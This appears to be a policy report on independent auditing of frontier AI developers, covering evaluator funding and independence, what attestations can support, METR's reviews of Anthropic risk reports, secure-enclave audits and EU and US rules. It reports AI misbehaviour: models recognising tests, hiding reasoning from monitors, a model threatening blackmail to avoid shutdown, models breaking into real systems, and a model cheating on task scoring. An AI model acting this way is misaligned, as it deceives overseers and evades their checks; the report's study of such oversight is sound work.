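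In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both seemed to give up control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. One said that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

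Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

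These replies are less reassuring than they sound. If "confidential" is defined as broadly as in OpenAI's published contract, the right to redact confidential information gives a company a lot of control. Anthropic is right that a new evaluator is more likely to misunderstand something, but a right to comment on the draft would deal with mistakes. A veto would also let the company suppress a correct finding. METR sent companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report* a week before publication, explicitly as a notice rather than a request for approval, and still made small corrections in response to their comments.

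To prevent leaks, the companies also discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, according to Reuters. An observer would probably discourage the evaluators from speaking frankly. Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover its relationships with developers, its funding, and its access to unreleased models.

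### Who pays

METR gets most of its income from donors and refuses both fees from frontier developers and donations from their employees. Even so, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. But METR does accept free use of developers' models, which also supports its research and engineering, so a developer could make METR's work much more expensive by ending that free use.

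Donors can have conflicts of interest as well. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. There is no sign that this has affected METR's findings, but evaluators should disclose a donor's shares in a developer just as they should disclose fees from the developer itself.

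Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that the organization generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price, because it wants the field to develop like larger, established industries. Apollo doesn't accept payment that depends on the outcome of an evaluation, and it doesn't take separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

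Evidence from finance suggests that such rules don't solve the whole problem. The rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for bond ratings until 1974, when it followed its competitor Moody's in charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Before the change, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterwards its ratings rose until the difference disappeared, and the increase was concentrated among bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. An agency that knows a client can take its next bond elsewhere has a reason to rate generously, even if the client isn't paying for a particular grade.

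*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. Later they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, the result doesn't show how much payment, assignment and rechecking each contributed.

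In both examples, outsiders can eventually check the answer, by seeing whether a bond defaults or by measuring emissions from the same chimney. It is harder to check a judgment about whether a frontier model might evade its monitors, so an evaluator has more room to be lenient without anyone noticing. Apollo has a real incentive to be honest, since its reputation is arguably its main asset and one dishonest report could ruin it, but the rating agencies had the same incentive.

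A pooled fund would copy part of the Gujarat design. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies jointly pay into an AI Assessment Fund, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum. No single developer would then be the evaluator's client. But the Forum belongs to the developers, who could collectively prefer lenient evaluators, so an outside board would need to choose who tests which company. This would fit practice in other kinds of assurance. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard, separates the party that commissions a review from the party under review, so a regulator or a fund could be the client.

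Philanthropy can fund work that no developer would want, but often only briefly. In a 2025 call for proposals on testing AI capabilities, Open Philanthropy expected to give between $200,000 and $5 million over six months to two years. Such a grant can more easily fund a new set of tests than a permanent team inside a company. Transluce, which has also appealed to donors, told them that more than 25 organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use its software for analysing AI agents. If any developer pays for that software, the open letter's rule on other business would be relevant, and Transluce should disclose the amount.

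Public contracts have begun to supplement donations. SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it, as part of a group led by FAR.AI, to develop tests for biological threats, after an award from CAISI. METR also receives some money from UK AISI and a small part of its income from a contract with the AI Office. Governments have their own interests in the results, so an evaluator is probably safest with several kinds of funder, each of which it could easily replace.

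### Protection for researchers and their sources

A researcher who tests a public model without the developer's help doesn't have to negotiate a contract but may lack legal protection. Terms of service often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, so a researcher who tests whether the safeguards work can lose their account or face a legal threat. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when the same flaw affects several. It recommends that developers protect responsible research and gives researchers a checklist for reporting flaws.

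Experts at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* called for a legal "safe harbour" to protect evaluators who act in good faith. Developers may worry that someone caught misusing a model would claim to be a researcher, so the protection could depend on conduct that is easy to check, such as reporting the flaw promptly and leaving other people's data alone. A safe harbour would not give researchers access to unreleased models.

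Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He later said in a podcast interview that the leak was a document about safety preparations, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing sensitive details. He also said the company had warned him earlier for giving board members a memo about its weak security. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal and disagreed with many of his claims about its work. Outsiders cannot tell whether the document contained real secrets without seeing it, but an employee who knew of the case might well hesitate to speak to an evaluator.

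California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to outside evaluators. For now, the developer's own permission is the most practical protection for staff who talk to evaluators. An Anthropic employee who talks to METR's team can cite the company's stated permission if a manager later objects. A contractual promise not to punish anyone for such a conversation would be stronger.

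### A shortage of evaluators

Independence is harder to protect when few organisations can do the work. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website and has placed a team of six at Anthropic. If it also placed teams of six at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, it would need 30 people, more than its entire listed technical staff. Reuters reported that the companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. This would reduce the risk of leaks but stop a small organisation from sharing its specialists between developers.

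Evaluators recruit from the same pool of people as the companies they examine. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it has to compete with developers for staff because the developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. METR advertises salaries competitive with the leading companies', and Transluce has hired research scientists from Google DeepMind. Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before founding an institute that promotes independent audits. He told Fortune, in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), that he learned at OpenAI that companies were working out the norms for outside testing on their own and nobody was forcing them to involve outside experts.

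People who move between developers and evaluators bring knowledge that an evaluator could hardly get otherwise. But someone who has just left a developer may still own its shares or feel loyal to former colleagues, and someone who hopes to join one may avoid offending it. Conflicts over future jobs are harder to deal with than those over past ones, because an evaluator can disclose where its staff have worked but not where they would like to work.

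Most countries have no national institute for testing AI models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links government evaluators, has only ten members, including the European Union. Its published guidance on automated tests could help a country without an institute start testing models that are already public, perhaps in languages that American and British testers rarely cover. The guidance wouldn't give that country early access. Even a well-funded institute can lose early access when it depends on foreign companies, as Britain found in September.

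### Would strict rules exclude the experts?

A very strict standard of independence would exclude almost every evaluator. A ban on taking fees from developers would rule out Apollo as it now operates, and a ban on accepting free use of models would rule out METR. Barring former employees of developers for several years would remove many of the people who know how these companies train and monitor their models. The remaining evaluators might not know enough to tell when a developer's explanation was wrong.

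This is a good argument against broad bans, but a much weaker one against rules aimed at particular conflicts. Apollo already keeps staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest, but lets them evaluate others. A former OpenAI engineer who has sold their shares could examine OpenAI after a waiting period, and a colleague from elsewhere could review the conclusions. Even these rules might leave a small evaluator with nobody available for a particular test. It could then run the test anyway and disclose the conflict, since a flawed test is usually better than none if the flaw is disclosed.

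The argument about expertise also doesn't apply to letting METR or SecureBio publish without approval, or to setting a minimum notice period before a developer can withdraw access, because neither would disqualify any experts. Developers could offer both now. Changing who selects and pays evaluators would take longer, because it requires a fund or regulator with enough expertise to choose well, and that body would have to recruit from the same small group of people.

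## What can an outside auditor attest to?

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can attest only to what its evidence supports. This can cover what a model did in a test, what a developer's records contain, and sometimes whether the developer's conclusions follow from the developer's evidence. The evaluator can't attest that a model is safe, no matter how good its access to the model and records is.

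### Why nobody can attest that a model is safe

A model's safety depends partly on things outside the model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Conrad Stosz of Transluce pointed out that it matters what people use a model for and who gets access to it. An auditor that called a model safe would be making a claim about future customers, tools and safeguards it has not seen.

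Calling a model "safe" is also a claim about everything it might do, of which a test covers only a small sample. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the settings in which evaluators test a model. Two models could give identical answers to every question in a test, even if one always behaves that way and the other recognises the test questions and behaves differently everywhere else. An auditor who sees only the answers can't tell which model they have, and asking more questions of the same kind won't help.

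An auditor can attest that a particular checkpoint failed particular tasks under particular conditions, because it observed the failure. That alone may not interest readers much, since they want to know whether the model is unable to do the tasks. To conclude that it is, the auditor has to assume that its own tools were good enough, that the model was trying, and that the developer hadn't suppressed the ability. It can test some of these assumptions and ask the developer about the rest, as METR does with its assurance checklist. If the auditor lists the assumptions in the attestation, readers will know which later discoveries would overturn the conclusion.

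### What an attestation should contain

A complete attestation for an imaginary model might read:

> Between 2 and 13 March, we tested the claim that checkpoint 7 of Model X completes an attack on a small company network in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts, the limit in the developer's safety policy. The model made 300 attempts, each on a network drawn at random from our set, and none succeeded. We had access to a helpful-only version and its chain of thought but could not fine-tune it. We are 95% confident that the model's success rate under these conditions is below 1%. We did not verify the developer's statement that it had not suppressed the model's hacking ability. This statement lapses on 13 September, or earlier if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools.

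| Element | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Checkpoint 7, helpful-only | Readers apply the result to a version nobody tested |
| Claim | Fewer than 1 success in 100 attempts | Readers assume the test also covered biology or deception |
| Standard | The limit in the developer's policy | Nobody can tell whether the result is a pass |
| Evidence | 300 attempts, no successes | Readers can't distinguish 3 attempts from 300 |
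| Access | Chain of thought, but no fine-tuning | Readers can't judge what the auditor might have missed |
| Confidence | 95%, with one unverified assumption | Readers take the result as proof |
| Expiry | Retraining, new tools or 13 September | The developer cites the result for later models |

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to include the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. This would require the developer to tell the auditor about relevant changes, because an outsider often can't see them.

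Evaluators already publish some of these elements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* opens with its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR also states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

### How much assurance?

An auditor also needs a way to tell readers how thorough its audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose doing this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. These differ from the Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues, which describe what an evaluator can do with a model.

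| Level | What the auditor does | What the audit can support | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers the company as a whole | Firmer conclusions, including some about company-level risks | A near-term goal |
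| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Higher confidence, but not enough to rule out deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies enough to detect material deception | A conclusion that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. METR's 11 weeks of work on Anthropic's data later in 2026 probably came closer to AAL-2 than anything before it, at least on the question of how fast the company's AI was improving.

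Accountants have dealt with the same problem for much longer. International standards let them offer several kinds of engagement, and the wording of the conclusion tells readers which kind they are getting:

| Engagement | Typical work | Form of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | Carrying out specific checks agreed with the client | A list of findings, with no opinion |
| Limited assurance | Mostly asking questions and looking for figures that don't fit | Nothing has come to the accountant's attention that suggests a material misstatement |
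| Reasonable assurance | Also testing controls and records, and getting confirmation from outsiders such as banks | In the accountant's opinion, the accounts are fair in all material respects |

A misstatement is material if it could change a reader's decisions. Companies usually get reasonable assurance on their annual accounts but often only limited assurance on their half-year figures. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and accountants warn that they can miss a carefully concealed fraud. AAL-4 would therefore be a stronger guarantee than an ordinary financial audit.

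Most pre-release tests are closest to agreed-upon procedures, because the evaluator runs certain tests and reports the results. It is a problem when a developer presents these findings as an opinion on the model. AI evaluators also have fewer outside sources to consult. An accountant can ask a bank to confirm how much money a company has, but no comparable third party can confirm how a developer trained its model.

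### Testing a developer's claims

An auditor can give an opinion only on a definite claim. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI begins with four claims, all about covert subversion. The table illustrates what evidence could refute each claim and what an auditor could honestly sign if it found no such evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that could refute it | What the auditor could sign |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A training run in which a subversive act earned a high score | We found no such reward in the runs we examined |
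| Strong tests do not provoke it | A test in which the model subverts its instructions | We saw none in this many attempts at these tests |
| Models have not attempted it during internal use | A record of an internal agent trying | We found no attempt in these logs, which cover this share of activity |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it | A planted example that the monitors miss | The monitors caught this many of the examples we planted |

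An auditor with access to only the finished model could make real progress on just one of these claims, by running strong tests. Checking the others requires access to training data, internal logs and the developer's monitoring system.

The claims also support one another. If a model recognises tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence, and the logs and monitors matter more. A safety case makes such connections explicit. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms. The main claim is broken into smaller claims, each backed by evidence, so an auditor can check them one at a time.

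Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has this structure. Its section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developer didn't intend, makes eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". It has four sub-claims:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
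- Experience with training processes deliberately designed to cause problems suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced it.
- The company's tests of the models' alignment make it unlikely.

Each sub-claim is weaker than the conclusion. Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the initial chance of severe misalignment is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each piece of evidence is three times as likely if the model is sound. Four independent pieces would multiply the odds in the model's favour by 81 (3⁴), leaving a risk of about 0.3%. If all four relied on the same kind of test, they might count for no more than one piece, and the risk would be about 8%. An auditor therefore has to check whether each sub-claim is true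 and how the sub-claims depend on each other. Here, if the model could hide its misalignment during tests, at least two of the sub-claims would probably be weaker, since Anthropic's experience with earlier models presumably also came partly from tests.

Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider can cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on that test.

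Anthropic's numbered claims partly provide the structure Cotra wants, but a claim that something is "very unlikely" is hard to refute, and other developers don't have to make the same claims. For now, an auditor can say more about whether a developer's argument is coherent than about whether a model meets a standard. Assessing the argument is still useful, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have shown.

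### A worked example: METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for the models Anthropic had deployed that summer. METR published its assessment the same day.

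METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the evidence behind its verdict. METR had Anthropic's report with and without redactions, an unredacted draft of the company's internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and the company's answers to the assurance checklist. It rated each main claim on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information, and whether METR agreed with the claim. The label "non-critical" means METR found at least one significant problem that did not threaten the report's overall conclusion.

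| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying Claude Opus 4 contributes very little to catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
| Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

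Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have had to plan any deception without writing the plan down, which seemed beyond a model that often failed at long tasks. METR replied that some deception might be simple enough to be "instinctual". Training could have taught the model to leave misaligned goals out of its chain of thought, or to recognise tests without reasoning about them. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion because it thought Opus 4's limited abilities made this unlikely. That reason would be weaker for a more capable model.

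METR also thought Anthropic was reading too much into experiments in which auditors had found planted misbehaviour. The misbehaviour was frequent and easy to trigger, so finding it was poor evidence that the auditors would catch something rare and subtle.

A written assurance can be wrong even if nobody lied. The most valuable part of the review was METR's question about one of Anthropic's checklist answers. Anthropic had said that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions rather than abandon them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

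Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to ensure that evaluators' new access to AI companies produces useful results. METR's experience suggests part of the answer. Anthropic's first reply alone would have left METR with a mistaken assurance. The useful evidence came from a follow-up question whose answer could have weakened the claim. An auditor should therefore report what it checked and what would have changed its conclusion, as well as the documents it saw.

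Other checks were less thorough. METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal Slack. By publication METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. An accountant might call most of this work limited assurance, since METR mainly read documents and asked questions. But METR stated its conclusion in the positive form ("we agree") that accountants use for reasonable assurance. It described its process in enough detail for a careful reader to account for this difference.

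#### Redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on how much the company had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redactions affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small and reasonable. They covered matters such as training methods and the filtering of training data.

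METR asked for more information about how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between its models. Anthropic added that it had shared an estimate of the increase in computing power with METR, but withheld the number from readers. METR then attested that this estimate and some details of Opus 4.1 were the only redacted material that affected its assessment. Readers therefore knew that an outside auditor had seen the number and found it relevant, even though they couldn't see it themselves.

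#### When the conclusion is right but the evidence is not

In its next full risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. In May METR (2026) agreed but found that the report did not adequately support the claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only this evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

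A claim can be true even if the developer hasn't shown that it is, and an auditor who could only answer "agree" or "disagree" would have hidden that difference. It matters most for the next model, when the later evidence won't exist yet.

The August report led to a more serious disagreement. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a threshold for AI accelerating its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared Anthropic's public account with the one it gave METR. Anthropic told the public that its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It told METR that its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but that it was "plausible" the company had exceeded the threshold. METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator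 implied an acceleration of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Nobody could have attested to Anthropic's public wording, "less than 2", with much confidence, because that requires an upper estimate below 2. METR's own estimate for October had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. An honest attestation would have stated that the figure was close to the threshold and that the evidence didn't settle which side it was on.

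Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference in wording. Auditors should therefore say whether a public report conveys the same degree of doubt as the private one, even when they can't quote the private one.

The reviews also vary in depth, and readers could easily give them the same weight without a description of each one's access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight" because it drew only on Anthropic's internal report. They add that the company could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The November review came from the much deeper investigation of Anthropic's research.

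### Proving which model took the test

METR had to trust that the models it heard about were the ones Anthropic used. Cryptography and secure hardware could remove some of the need for trust. A hash changes completely if anyone alters a single number in a file, and a secure enclave can run a test without exposing the model or the questions. Together they could produce a technical attestation:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, and the auditor publishes a hash of its test program and questions.
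2. Both load their encrypted files into the enclave, where neither can read the other's.
3. The hardware computes the hashes of what it has loaded and runs the test.
4. It signs a record of the hashes and the result, using a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in.
5. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records. If the released model runs on similar hardware, customers can also check that its hash matches.

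In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues proposed a system of this kind, called "attestable audits", and built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's openly available Llama 3.1. The system is designed for cases in which the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. It offers what *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls "mutual privacy".

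Published hashes would have let METR confirm for itself whether OpenAI released the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max checkpoint that METR had tested.

But the developer could change the filters, the system prompt or the tools without altering a hash of the weights, so the record would need hashes of those too. Even a harmless correction to the system prompt would then break the match. The method also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly defeated secure hardware by physically tampering with it, and a developer that owns the servers could do the same.

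A signed record does not make a bad test good. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 UK AISI criticised many tests of whether models secretly pursue their own goals. AISI found that the tests often relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and that people overstated what the results showed. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional employee who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Much of the press coverage did not mention that the researchers had set out to provoke blackmail and had repeatedly closed off the model's other options.

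An enclave could prove that Opus 4 wrote the blackmail threat, but not how often the model would do this in an ordinary office. The claim that "this model blackmails people" is hard to support from one contrived scenario, just as "this model is safe" is hard to support from a set of passed tests. Precise attestations therefore protect developers as well as the public.

### What remains out of reach

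#### Models that recognise tests

The 95% confidence in the imaginary attestation applies only to attempts like those in the test. If the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, even a million clean attempts would set no upper bound on how often it misbehaves elsewhere. An auditor should therefore report how often it found signs, in the model's chain of thought or internal computations, that the model recognised the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that the chain-of-thought evidence could disappear if competition pushes developers towards models that don't reason in readable text.

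#### Records that nobody searched

Auditors of internal use often have to attest that something didn't happen, which requires complete records. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

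Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An auditor that had checked the search could attest to that result, but should also describe the scan, because an incident that left no visible sign of internet access would have been among the 98% of transcripts that Claude never reviewed. Another reason for caution is that Claude was reviewing the conduct of its own family of models.

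#### Changes after the test

METR's November review assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July. By the time METR published it, 16 weeks later, Anthropic had finished training at least two more internal models, according to dates in The Indian Express. METR made the July date clear in the review, but readers had to consult its separate investigation to learn about the models in use in November.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen requests. If an auditor had confirmed that the filter worked just before the gap began, the attestation could have been misleading for almost a year. An expiry date on the attestation would have shortened that period, and automated tests that repeatedly sent forbidden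 requests might have revealed the gap within days.

#### Results that depend on how you count

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why precise numbers call for caution. METR estimated the model's time horizon on the same tasks at anywhere from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. Even if secure hardware had certified the runs perfectly, the disagreement would remain, because it is about what should count as success.

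Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does the work as intended. Counting it as success may better indicate what the model can achieve when it ignores the rules, although a trick that fools a test's scoring program may be useless in a real task. An attestation that gave only the 11-hour figure could be accurate and still mislead someone worried about a model that breaks rules. METR avoided this by publishing the results from each way of counting.

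## What do laws and public commitments require?

Developers agreed voluntarily to nearly all the testing and auditing described so far. The European Union and three American states now require some of it by law, and the largest companies have publicly promised more. News reports tend to call all of this "mandatory testing", but it involves four different duties:

- Disclosure: the developer must state whether outsiders tested the model. "Nobody did" can be a lawful answer.
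- Testing: the developer must have outsiders test the model.
- Audit: an outsider must check the developer's practices against a standard, which may not involve testing the model at all.
- Approval: the developer can't release the model until someone else agrees.

| Instrument | Disclosure | Testing | Audit | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, followed through its Code of Practice | Yes, to the EU's AI Office | Yes, with two exceptions | Only security reviews, in some cases | No |
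| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, publicly | No | Yes, annually from 2028 | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes, publicly | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, publicly | No | No | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | No, but they regulate auditors | No |
| White House Accord, 2026 | No | No | A promise to use an outside auditor or evaluator | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A promise to explain any outside role | A promise to consider outside results "as appropriate" | No | No |
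| White House commitments, 2023 | No specific promise about outsiders | A promise of outside testing before release | No | No |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, which is legally binding, requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models "with systemic risk" and to reduce the risks they find. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act doesn't require outside evaluation. That requirement comes from a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply, while those that don't, such as Meta, must show this another way.

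Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, independent external evaluators must test a signatory's model for systemic risk before it goes on the market, with two exceptions. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company must foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and the company must know of no other change that would materially raise the risk. This suits minor updates, but a new flagship model shouldn't qualify, since it will normally score higher than its predecessor. The company can use as its safe reference almost any model it was selling before the Code came out, unless it has reasonable grounds to think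 that model's risks are unacceptable. It could therefore release an update even if no outsider had ever tested either version.

The second exception applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. Evaluators are scarce, so some companies will use this exception honestly, but others could offer terms that a good evaluator would refuse and then report that nobody was available. To limit this, the Code requires the company to justify the exception to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, and to count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

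An evaluator qualifies if it has significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models, suitable information security and, if it will see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect them. The company must give the evaluator enough access, information, time and computing power. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time for most tests, not as a fixed minimum. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15% of 20 days.

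Some of the Code's best protections for evaluators apply only after release. Signatories must then give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing. Nor can they block publication of a finding for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. This limit is much better than the clause in OpenAI's published contract, which sets no deadline for approving a report. But the Code doesn't extend the limit to tests before release, when a warning would be most useful.

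#### What the Commission can check itself

By the time a model goes on the market, the signatory must send the AI Office an unredacted Model Report. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, describes the outside evaluators' access, and includes any reports they have made available. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter one first. The AI Office may therefore first read the evidence when customers already have the model.

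An early draft of the Code listed the AI Office among the outsiders who could test a model before deployment, according to a passage quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. Under the final Code, the company appoints its evaluators.

Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to use its own powers under the AI Act. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model if it lacks the information to judge compliance or wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can use its own staff or independent experts for the evaluation, and it can require access through an API or to source code. CAISI and UK AISI have no comparable right. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to companies that never signed the Code.

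The Commission doesn't have to evaluate every model, and it may not have the staff to evaluate many. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote in 2025 that the AI Office's staff were exceptional but few, and they wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. If the Commission doesn't raise the threshold or focus on the most capable models, it could spend much of its time on models that pose little danger.

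### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the new law with earlier ones that rely mostly on documents written by the developers.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits of each "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The Act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

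The audit covers compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks and reports. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside evaluators, but the Act doesn't require it to use any.

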